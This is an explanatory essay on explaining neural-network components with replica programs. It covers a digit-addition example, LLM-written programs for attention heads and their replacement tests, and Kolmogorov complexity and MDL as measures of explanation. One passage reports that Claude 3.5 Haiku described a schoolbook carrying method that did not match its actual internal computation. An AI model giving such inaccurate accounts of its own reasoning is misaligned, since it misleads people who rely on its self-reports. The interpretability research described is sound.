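# When a program that copies a network component explains it

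## What does it mean to explain a network component with a program?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Nobody writes down the method a network uses. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough, so anyone who wants to know the method has to recover it afterwards. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

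Some researchers now try to explain one part of a network, which I will call a component, by writing a short program that gives the same outputs, or by having a language model write one. Such a program is a replica of the component. A replica can produce those outputs by a method very different from the component's, and it isn't obvious when that should count against it as an explanation.

### The parts of a transformer

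Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. It turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each add something to them. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers have added.

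A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that work side by side. At each position $i$ a head multiplies the residual stream by one weight matrix to get a query vector $q_i$, and by another to get a key vector $k_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

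$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query vector. The full grid of these weights is the head's attention pattern, and it fixes how much each token draws on each earlier one. Moving the information is a separate step. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head multiplies each earlier vector $x_j$ by a value matrix and an output matrix, and adds the weighted total to the residual stream at position $i$:

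$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

A head's attention pattern determines where the information comes from, and its value and output matrices determine what the head moves. A person can plot the pattern and look at it, but the vectors that the head moves have no obvious interpretation, which is why *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the value and output step as the opaque half of attention. A program that reproduces only the pattern leaves that half unexplained.

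The other block is the feedforward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. In its standard form, it multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. Each output of that function is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron also has a fixed output vector. The block scales each output vector by its neuron's activation, sums the results, and adds the sum to the residual stream.

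### Prediction, replacement and an account of the steps

A researcher can hold a program written for a component to three different standards. The least demanding is that the program predicts the component's outputs. To check this, the researcher runs the network on a stated set of inputs, records the component's outputs and measures how closely the program's outputs agree with them. This agreement is the output match, and it applies only to those inputs.

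A replacement test checks more than whether the program's output matches the component's. The researcher removes the component from the running network, passes the program's output to the later layers instead, and measures how the model's predictions change. Predictions can get worse even when the outputs match closely, because a small error may affect a quantity that a later layer depends on. They can also hold up when the match is poor, because almost any program can replace a component that the later layers barely use without visible harm. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) reports both output match and the effect of replacement for real attention heads, using programs that replaced only the attention pattern.

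The researcher may instead want an account of the steps, in which the program's intermediate values correspond to the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this explanatory faithfulness and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement in outputs. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness over a given data distribution to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt the same distinction and warn that an interpretation tied only to behaviour describes what a model does but not how it does it. I will call the correspondence between steps mechanistic faithfulness.

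*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, points out that many sorting algorithms return the same sorted list but use different steps to produce it. It also gives a small example in which the original network takes the absolute value of each number in its input. The replica is a transcoder, a substitute trained to keep only a few units active at a time. When one particular input made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit that responded to that input and produced the entire output for it. The transcoder had memorised that answer, whereas the original network computes it the same way as for any other input.

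Even if a program matches a component's outputs and the network runs as before with the program in its place, a safety researcher has reason to care whether the two follow the same steps, mostly because of untested inputs. A component in a large model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, and two methods that agree on every tested input may differ on the next one. A researcher looking for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is concerned with those untested inputs, and a good output match on ordinary text is weak evidence about them. Knowing the component's steps would be better evidence, if the researcher could get it. It would also show where to intervene, since a researcher can remove a stage of the computation or set an alarm on an intermediate value only if that stage or value exists in the network as well as in the program.

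Not everyone needs this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) discusses a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. An engineer who wants to replace an attention head with code that uses less compute could reasonably stop once the replacement works.

Asking a model for its steps is not a reliable way to learn them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found that one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

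### A component that adds two digits

The last-digit part of that sum is small enough to study completely. Suppose a network contains a component that receives two digits, $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 9, and returns the last digit of their sum. Given 7 and 5, it returns 2. Suppose also that it is right on all 100 possible inputs. This is an idealisation, because in a real transformer the digits arrive as vectors, mixed with other information, and the answer leaves as a vector too. Assume that someone has already worked out how the input and output vectors encode the digits, so that only the computation between them is unknown.

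Here are five programs for it, in Python:

```python
from math import pi, cos, sin

TABLE = ["0123456789", "1234567890", "2345678901", "3456789012",
         "4567890123", "5678901234", "6789012345", "7890123456",
         "8901234567", "9012345678"]

def table(a, b):
    return int(TABLE[a][b])

def remainder(a, b):
    return (a + b) % 10

def subtraction(a, b):
    s = a + b
    if s >= 10:
        s = s - 10
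    return s

def rotation(a, b):
    t = 2 * pi / 10
    x = cos(t*a) * cos(t*b) - sin(t*a) * sin(t*b)
    y = sin(t*a) * cos(t*b) + cos(t*a) * sin(t*b)
    return max(range(10), key=lambda d: x * cos(t*d) + y * sin(t*d))

def plain_sum(a, b):
    return a + b
```

The first is a lookup table that stores an output for each of the 100 inputs and computes nothing else. The remainder program adds the digits and uses the `%` sign to get the remainder when the sum is divided by 10. The subtraction program also adds the digits, but then subtracts 10 if the sum is 10 or more.

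The rotation program needs more explanation. Picture a clock face with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9 and 36 degrees apart. The program starts at the mark for $a$ and turns by the angle that belongs to $b$. For 7 and 5 that is 252 degrees plus 180 degrees, or 432, which is one full turn and 72 degrees more, and the mark at 72 degrees is 2. The lines for `x` and `y` are the ordinary formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum of two angles. The last line gives each digit $d$ the score

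$$x\cos\theta_d + y\sin\theta_d = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_d), \qquad \theta_n = \frac{2\pi n}{10},$$

which equals 1 for the correct digit and at most about 0.81 for any other. The full turn drops out because the circle closes on itself, so the program never has to check whether the sum passed 10.

The plain sum is correct whenever $a + b$ is below 10, which holds for 55 of the 100 pairs. On the other 45 it returns a number from 10 to 18.

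| Program | Value on the way, for 7 and 5 | Output | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | none | 2 | 100 |
| Remainder | 12 | 2 | 100 |
| Subtraction | 12, then "at least 10" | 2 | 100 |
| Rotation | the point at 72 degrees | 2 | 100 |
| Plain sum | none | 12 | 55 |

Researchers have reported something like the table and something like the rotation in real models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found internal signals that they compare to a lookup table. One of them responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. They found it using a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's feedforward blocks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that such a substitute can match the model's behaviour while replacing a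 computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. What looks like one table entry could therefore be several steps in Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues also tested the real model by swapping the 6-and-9 signal for a 9-and-9 signal in a passage where it was about to give the year 1995, and it gave 1998 instead. A lookup table would produce that change, but I think a computation of several steps with the same end result might well produce it too.

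Evidence for the rotation comes from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the model's addition to 28 neurons in one layer. The neurons fall into groups, and each group has its own circle, which makes a full turn every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 units. The output vectors of the neurons in a group add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum on that circle, so the angle on the circle of 10 gives the sum's last digit. Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut the model's addition accuracy from 95% to 24%.

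Even the plain sum has a practical side. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for groups of neurons that handle one digit position each. They copied the activations of the units group from one problem into another, and in Llama 3 8B this changed the units digit alone, as intended, in about half of the addition problems. To keep the positions from interfering, they chose problems in which no column carries. But then the two units digits always sum to less than 10, and on those 55 pairs all five programs agree. A researcher with only that data could not tell the plain sum from the other four by its outputs. (Baeumel and colleagues ran a further experiment with carries on Llama 3 8B, and report the same mechanisms there.)

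### What would settle the matter

Comparing outputs on all 100 inputs shows that the plain sum doesn't exactly replicate the digit component, but it doesn't distinguish between the other four programs. Replacing the component with each program doesn't distinguish between them either. If the four programs return the same digit for every input, and the same translation turns that digit back into a vector, the rest of the network receives the same vector from each.

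The programs' intermediate values do differ. The pairs 7 and 5 and 1 and 1 both give 2, but the remainder and subtraction programs pass through 12 for the first pair and 2 for the second, while the rotation program reaches the same point on the circle for both. Researchers can look for that difference inside the component. Feucht and colleagues ran an equivalent test with months, copying part of Llama's internal state from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, made the model output different numbers. Llama apparently has the full sum before it turns the sum into a month.

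A value that a program computes may also be missing from the network. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applied linear probes to a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. These probes are simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from a network's activations. They recovered the last digit of each number being added, but almost nothing about the last digit of the sum.

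*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a stand-in used to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a network, and scores it by its average error on them. If every question has the form "what does the component return for $a$ and $b$?", a table of the component's inputs and outputs is a perfect explanation. If the set also includes "what would it return if this internal value were different?", a program needs a rule for which activations stand for which of its variables. Méloux and colleagues include this in their definition of a mechanistic explanation, which consists of an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs.

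Which of the five programs explains the component depends on which questions an explanation has to answer correctly, and on whether a short program deserves more credit than a table that answers them equally well. It also depends on what experiment could show that the component, given 7 and 5, computes 12 or moves around a circle before it outputs 2.

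## How well do programs written by a language model replace attention heads?

Researchers described parts of networks with formulas and sentences for several years before they asked language models to write programs that do so. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) looked for a logical expression that is true on the same inputs that make a neuron fire, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for a neuron in an image classifier. The score was the number of places in the images where the neuron fires and the expression is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. The average score was 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, so even the longer formulas accounted for only a small part of what the neurons did. One neuron previously labeled "bullring" was found to respond to sports fields in general, except football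 fields. There were too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas kept the ten best at each length and built on those. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaced this shortcut with a search that always finds the best-scoring expression.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used the weights of the image classifier InceptionV1 to work out how a family of its neurons detects curves. They then built new neurons from scratch to follow the same steps. The hand-built neurons respond much as the natural ones do over a range of curve sizes and orientations. Because they had derived the steps from the weights, the match in outputs served as a check on their account of how the natural neurons work. Doing this for a single family of neurons took a team of experts a great deal of work.

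Language models made it possible to describe every neuron in a network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron responds to. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it alone. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and OpenAI warned that even a good description describes a correlation and could fail on unusual text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the same neurons fire on all and only the strings that their descriptions cover, and whether intervening on a neuron affects how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence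 had high error rates, and intervening on their neurons had little or no effect. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, researchers have since extended the method from neurons to other units, but nobody can yet automatically describe an arbitrary circuit of many components working together.

A verbal description can also be vague, and nobody can run it in place of the neuron. Hayes, Li and Andreas chose programs largely because a program has neither problem.

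### From recorded attention to Python code

*ViewLLM*, an August 2025 project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, gave a few example programs for attention patterns and a plan to automate the work. One program sends all of each token's weight to the next token. Another links words that depend on each other grammatically, and a third sends weight to punctuation later in the sentence. In the full study, published in June 2026, Hayes and colleagues had a language model write a program for every attention head in four models.

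The four models are BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. BERT fills in missing words, and its tokens can attend to tokens on both sides. The other three predict the next token, and their tokens cannot attend to later ones. The four models have 1,664 attention heads in total.

The researchers first ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in very simple English, and recorded every head's attention pattern. They chose simple text because they expected it to make a single head's behaviour easier to isolate. They then kept the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights and turned them into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The prompt lists pairs of tokens with the weight between them, sorted into bands from strong to weak. For one head in GPT-2's first layer, nearly all the listed pairs join a token to itself, with weights close to 1.

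The language model's task is to write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the whole attention matrix. The prompt lists possible patterns to look for, such as attention to the previous token or the first token, grammatical relations, and mixtures of position and grammar. The function may call spaCy and NLTK, two language-processing libraries, so a ten-line program can depend on a far longer parser.

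Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, wrote the programs in the final library. It worked from the text and the attention weights, without the head's queries, keys or weight matrices. Each program takes a raw sentence as input, whereas the head takes vectors that earlier layers have processed.

Next, the researchers ran each candidate and measured how far its output was from the recorded patterns using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Programs that failed to run got the worst possible score. The language model then revised the top candidate for each head once, after seeing the real and predicted attention side by side for the examples on which the program had done best and worst. The researchers kept whichever version did better on held-out stories.

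The whole library came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150, or nine cents per head. Hand analysis on the scale of *Curve Circuits* would cost far more. I think the low cost is the strongest argument for the method, however one judges the results.

### What the match score measures

To report how well a program fits a head, Hayes and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU), a version of the score that Mu and Andreas used. Write $a_{i,j}$ for the weight that the head gives from token $i$ to token $j$, as before, and $p_{i,j}$ for the weight that the program gives. Then

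$$\operatorname{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(a_{i,j},\,p_{i,j})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(a_{i,j},\,p_{i,j})}$$

The score is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if they never put weight in the same place.

Suppose that a head gives 0.9 of each token's weight to the first token of the text and spreads the other 0.1 over the remaining tokens. Here is a program for it:

```python
import numpy as np

def first_token(tokens):
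    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1.0      # every token attends only to the first
    return A
```

In each row, the smaller of the two weights is 0.9 at the first token and 0 everywhere else, totaling 0.9. The larger is 1 at the first token and the head's weight everywhere else, totaling 1.1. The program therefore scores $0.9/1.1$, or about 82%. It scores slightly higher on short texts, because the first token in a backward-looking model can attend only to itself, so the program always gets that row right. The program uses only the text's length, so it would return the same matrix for a recipe and a legal contract with the same number of tokens.

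The same arithmetic works for any program. Let $d$ be the share of the attention weight that the program puts in the wrong place, averaged over the rows. The smaller weights in a row then sum to $1-d$ on average. For any two numbers, the smaller plus the larger equals their sum, and each pattern's row sums to 1, so the larger weights must sum to $1+d$. This gives

$$\operatorname{IoU} = \frac{1-d}{1+d}, \qquad d = \frac{1-\operatorname{IoU}}{1+\operatorname{IoU}}$$

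A program with a score of 0.69 misplaces about 18% of the weight, and one with a score of 0.28 misplaces about 56%.

The formula treats all misplaced weight alike, so a program can score well while missing the most interesting thing a head does. A head might attend to the first token almost all the time, but put all its weight on the earlier occurrence when the current token is a name that has appeared before. If this happens at one token in twenty, a program that always attends to the first token misplaces 5% of the weight and scores 0.95/1.05, or about 90%, even though it misses the only part of the head's behavior that depends on the text.

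### How closely the programs fit

After writing a program for each head, Hayes and colleagues searched each model's whole library for the program that best matched each head. They call the program written for a head its intended program and the best match its best program. The scores in the study's main text differ from those in its appendix.

| Model | Heads | Mean best score, main text | Mean best score, appendix | Mean intended score | Heads with a better program from another head |
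| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | – | – | – |

The gaps of seven or eight points could come from a different set of test sentences or a different version of the library. They don't change the overall conclusion, but it seems safer to use the lower figures where both exist. By those figures, the typical best program misplaces about a quarter of the attention weight in GPT-2 and a fifth in TinyLlama. Both sets of scores are well above the researchers' scores for uniform attention and for attention to random tokens. BERT fits worst of the four models, which the researchers attribute to its two-way attention, since this allows more complicated patterns.

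Hayes and colleagues also conclude that larger models are easier to fit, and suggest that having more heads lets each one do a narrower job. But their appendix describes the scores in Llama-3B as generally moderate, in contrast to high-confidence matches in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with mean scores of 79% for Llama-3B and 69% for GPT-2. The average score could also be higher in a bigger model without any head being more specialised, if a larger share of its heads do little on simple stories except attend to the first token.

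Perhaps the most surprising result in the study is in the last column of the table. In TinyLlama, the best program in the library was one written for a different head 99.9% of the time, so only one of the 704 heads was matched best by its own program. Assigning the programs at random would also give about one. In GPT-2, six of the 144 heads were matched best by their own programs. Showing Claude a particular head's attention therefore seems to have done little to help it write the right program for that head, and most of the fit comes from searching the library afterwards.

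"Attend to the previous token" can be a good description of a head even if it was written for a different head. The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that a language model can work out a head's rule from its behaviour, and better support to the idea that a library of a few hundred rough rules covers much of what attention heads do on simple stories. A stronger model might be much better at working out the rule, since Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the models available in late 2026.

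If one program is the best match for fifty heads, it can't explain how those heads differ. Hayes and colleagues report that a narrow set of recurring programs dominates nearly all layers of Llama-3B, and they caution that heads with the same kind of program can still behave quite differently. They give the example of heads that mostly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else, which is similar to the imaginary head above.

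The language model also sorted the programs into six categories. First-token programs dominate the early layers of GPT-2, and grammar-based programs are more common in the middle layers. Many heads attend to the first token because their weights must sum to one, even when no token is useful to them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models learn to put this surplus weight on the earliest tokens, especially the marker at the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

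### Putting the programs into the model

Hayes and colleagues then ran the replacement test, replacing the heads' attention patterns with the programs' output and leaving each head's value and output matrices unchanged. They replaced the heads in descending order of their programs' match scores.

The first measure of damage was perplexity on TinyStories, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 16%, which means that the probability of the correct next token fell by about 14% on (geometric) average. Whether that loss is small depends on the purpose, but it is noticeable for a language model. The test text also came from the same collection of stories that Claude had seen when it wrote the programs.

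Replacing heads with a simple positional pattern instead of the programs did far more damage. In TinyLlama, it raised perplexity by more than 1,000% when only 5% of the heads, or about 35, were replaced. Programs with better match scores also raised perplexity less, and the rank correlation between the two was stronger than 0.9 in every model.

The researchers also ran the altered models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQA and COPA. These cover science questions and everyday reasoning, and are quite unlike children's stories. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads didn't significantly reduce accuracy. For comparison, they gave the heads programs drawn at random from the wrong category, so that a head that matched a first-token program might receive a grammatical one. This table shows the models' accuracy with wrong-category programs in 25% of their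 heads, averaged over three random draws:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 27.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 56.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.5% | 25.5% | 32.3% |
| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 37.0% | 36.2% | 36.8% |
| COPA | 50% | 52.7% | 55.3% | 52.3% |

Most of these scores are close to chance. The choice of program clearly matters, because replacing a quarter of the heads with wrong programs ruins even the largest of the three models, while replacing a somewhat larger share with matched programs does not.

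Each benchmark accuracy is based on 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a real loss of a few points could easily be mistaken for noise. The categories also overlap. Hayes and colleagues set a limit on how similar the average patterns of different categories could be, and none of the three models met it. Some of the "wrong" programs may therefore have been fairly close to the right ones, which would make the comparison understate the difference between them.

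### Would deleting the heads do as well?

Hayes and colleagues conclude from the benchmark results that programs can do nearly the whole job of up to 30–40% of a model's heads. I don't think the comparisons with a positional pattern and with wrong-category programs are enough to support this, because deleting a head by setting its contribution to zero (zero-ablation) may also do no harm. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work on pruning, the removal of parts that a network can spare, which found that models can do without many of their heads. If a model works equally well with nothing in a head's place, a successful replacement doesn't show that the program does the head's job.

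It may seem strange that deleting a head can be harmless when giving it the wrong program is so destructive. A small example shows how this happens. Take the head that gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token, and suppose that each token's value vector is a single number: 0.1 for the first token and 5 for every other token. The head's output is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.59$$

The first-token program outputs 0.1 and is off by 0.49, while deletion gives 0 and is off by 0.59. A program that attends to the previous token outputs 5 and is off by 4.41. This wrong program sends the later layers a lot of information that the head would mostly have left out, whereas the first-token program and deletion both send almost none. Deletion is the better comparison in a case like this, because beating the wrong program is easy and gives little evidence that the right program captured anything.

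The order of replacement makes the problem worse. The researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, and many well-matched heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites evidence that such heads cluster in highly redundant parts of a network, and treats them as candidates for removal. Removing the first token can still seriously damage a model that has learned to rely on it, so the token can matter even where many of the individual heads that attend to it don't. If the heads that are easiest to write programs for are also the least important to the model, this could account for much of the strong correlation between match score and damage. Perplexity can stay low after a replacement because the program is good or because almost any harmless substitute would work.

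Attention patterns alone can't separate these cases. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) makes this point about earlier work that used only attention weights to decide which heads were inactive. It also considers value vectors and the head's output, since a head can be inactive in several ways.

Hayes and colleagues say they wanted to explain all heads, including those a model can do without, because such heads may still have learned features that help predict how the model generalises. This is reasonable, since a program that predicts attention to the first token can accurately describe a dispensable head. Their claim about attention patterns would therefore stand even if deleting the same heads did no harm. But in that case, the fact that the model still works with the programs in place would not show that they capture the heads' function. They also suggest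 that the improved accuracy of some models at low replacement levels may be similar to the effect of pruning.

A head could support the stronger claim only if deleting it hurts the model's performance and replacing it with a program prevents most of that harm. For example, if deleting a head raises perplexity by 10% and replacing it with a program raises it by 1%, the program has restored something the model uses. If both changes raise perplexity by 0.1%, the test is uninformative, however high the match score is. Comparing these effects for each head would be more useful than giving a total for a quarter of the heads, which mixes the two kinds.

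### Could a fixed pattern do the same?

A program may beat deletion without using anything about the text. A natural check is to replace each head with its average attention pattern, which depends on token positions but is the same for every input. If the average pattern does as well as the program, the program's use of words and grammar contributes little.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, tried using average attention patterns to make training more efficient. Halfway through training a model with 124 million parameters, they picked the quarter of its heads whose attention varied least between inputs, froze those heads' patterns at their averages, and continued training. The final perplexity was 0.77% higher than that of an ordinary model. For a model with a billion parameters, the increase was 0.51%. Choosing the heads at random nearly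 doubled the increase in the smaller model.

These numbers can't be fairly compared with the 16% that Hayes and colleagues report, although they look far better. Here the rest of the network had half of training to adapt to the frozen heads, while Hayes and colleagues changed a finished model. Li and colleagues also found that, at 25% of heads, even patterns built from random positional preferences ended up only slightly worse than the averages. If the network can adapt to random patterns, its performance after a replacement isn't much evidence about what the original pattern was for.

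They also compared fixed patterns with deletion. With the same amount of training text, freezing the selected heads gave lower perplexity than deleting them. When training time was equal instead, deletion did better because the smaller model processed more text. Deleting heads chosen by how sensitive the model's loss is to their output did better than the fixed patterns in both comparisons. So a head whose pattern is easy to write down isn't necessarily one the model can do without, and a researcher has to measure both properties even though they overlap.

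*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) put constant attention matrices into pretrained encoders, the family of models that includes BERT. About 90% of the constant matrices had a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the beginning of the text or the end of a segment. The paper concludes that many heads mostly follow fixed patterns. This is somewhat at odds with the poor fit that Hayes and colleagues found for BERT. Perhaps the fixed part of BERT's attention is simple and the rest is hard to describe, or perhaps Claude's programs missed some simple patterns that an average would have captured. Testing average patterns on the same heads would help to decide between these explanations.

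### Heads the programs don't cover

Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of heads score below 0.6, which means that even the best program in the library misplaces more than a quarter of their attention. They think these poorly fitted heads are the main reason that benchmark accuracy falls when they replace many heads. They also note that many of the high-scoring programs aren't very complex, and they expect that covering the remaining heads will take more rounds of revision with better feedback. They eventually want a complete set of programs for a model's attention, though this still wouldn't describe what information the heads move or what the feedforward blocks do.

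In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks instead of records of their behaviour. Without using any tools, the model read the 17,253 weights of one game-playing network and correctly identified the game as Breakout, with a stated confidence of 99%. Recognising what a small network is for falls far short of writing a faithful program for a head in Llama-3B, but the result suggests that a language model writing such programs could use the head's weights as well as its attention patterns.

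More rounds of revision on the same stories can't reveal how a head behaves on other kinds of text, but the weights might. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) studied a head in layer 16 of Meta's Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions on code much worse. Hayes and colleagues asked in 2025 whether heads do the same thing on all types of sentences, but their later study recorded attention only on children's stories, and none of its six benchmarks tests programming. If a head like the one in Llama is also dormant on stories, a language model would probably write a first-token program for it. The program would match the head well on stories, and deleting the head would look harmless, but neither result would hold on code.

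## When is a program more than a lookup table?

The lookup table and the formula $(a+b) \bmod 10$ match the digit component equally well, but they clearly differ in size. The table stores 100 answers, while the formula takes one short line. The formula seems to have captured something about the component because it gives the same answers with a shorter program. Algorithmic information theory, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, makes this idea precise by measuring the length of programs in bits.

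### The shortest program

The component's outputs, written in a row from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, form a string of 100 digits that starts 01234567891234567890. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops, in a fixed general-purpose programming language. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. A program can also print any string by quoting it in full, so $K(x)$ is never much more than the length of $x$.

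Most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in $2^k$ has a program shorter than $n-k$ bits. Similarly, there are $10^{100}$ tables of 100 digits, and programs of up to 64 bits can print fewer than one in $10^{80}$ of them. Tables that a short formula can reproduce are therefore very rare, but concluding anything about inputs outside the table takes further argument.

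The length of a program depends on the language, but only up to a point. Suppose the shortest Java program that prints $x$ has a certain length. A LISP programmer can print $x$ too, by writing a Java translator in LISP and putting the Java program after it. The shortest LISP program is thus longer than the shortest Java program by at most the size of the translator, and the same argument works in the other direction. For any two general-purpose languages,

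$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C,$$

where $C$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. This is the invariance theorem. For a string of a billion bits, $C$ hardly matters. For the 100 digits, it can be larger than everything else in the comparison, because a translator for a whole language takes far more room than the string. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly regard a statement that one particular string has a complexity of so many bits as not very meaningful. The theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer.

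No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one existed, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because only a very long program can print that string. Any program that prints $x$ gives an upper bound on $K(x)$, but it is hard to show that no shorter program exists. This limits the theory's use for replicas less than one might expect, because a single program much shorter than the table is enough to show that the table has a pattern.

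A language model can look for such programs. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, gave models sequences of numbers taken from text, audio, DNA and random synthetic programs, and asked for the shortest program that prints each one. In one example, a sequence of 74 numbers takes 592 bits to write out, but a 320-bit program in a small language they designed prints it. The program uses three runs of evenly spaced numbers and repeats an earlier stretch of the sequence. Counting bits shows that more than half of it is still a lookup table, because 181 bits go on a list of 22 numbers copied out in full. Some of the models' failed attempts were in effect lookup tables too, as they repeated the input sequence in an overcomplicated way.

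### The digit component in bits

Kolmogorov complexity requires a program that gets every symbol right, and replicas rarely do. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, allows a program to make mistakes but charges for correcting them. As Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, sets it out, the best hypothesis $H$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises

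$$L(H) + L(D \mid H).$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. Here, $H$ is a program, $D$ is the component's 100 outputs, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length in bits of a list of corrections to the program's outputs. A description made of these two parts is called a two-part code.

The table takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, for each of its 100 digits, which makes 332 bits in total, and it needs no corrections. The formula `(a+b)%10` needs none either, and its eight characters take 64 bits at eight bits each. The plain sum `a+b` has only three characters but needs 45 corrections. Each correction takes about 10 bits, with $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, to identify the input and another 3.3 to give the right output.

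| Program | Bits for the program | Corrections | Bits for corrections | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 332 | 0 | 0 | 332 |
| `(a+b)%10` | 64 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| `(a+b)%10`, if the component breaks the rule on 26 inputs | 64 | 26 | 259 | 323 |
| `a+b` | 24 | 45 | 448 | 472 |

With 27 irregular outputs, the formula and its corrections would take 333 bits, one more than the table. By this count, the formula is a shorter description than the table if it gets at least 74 of the 100 outputs right. The plain sum with its corrections is longer than the table.

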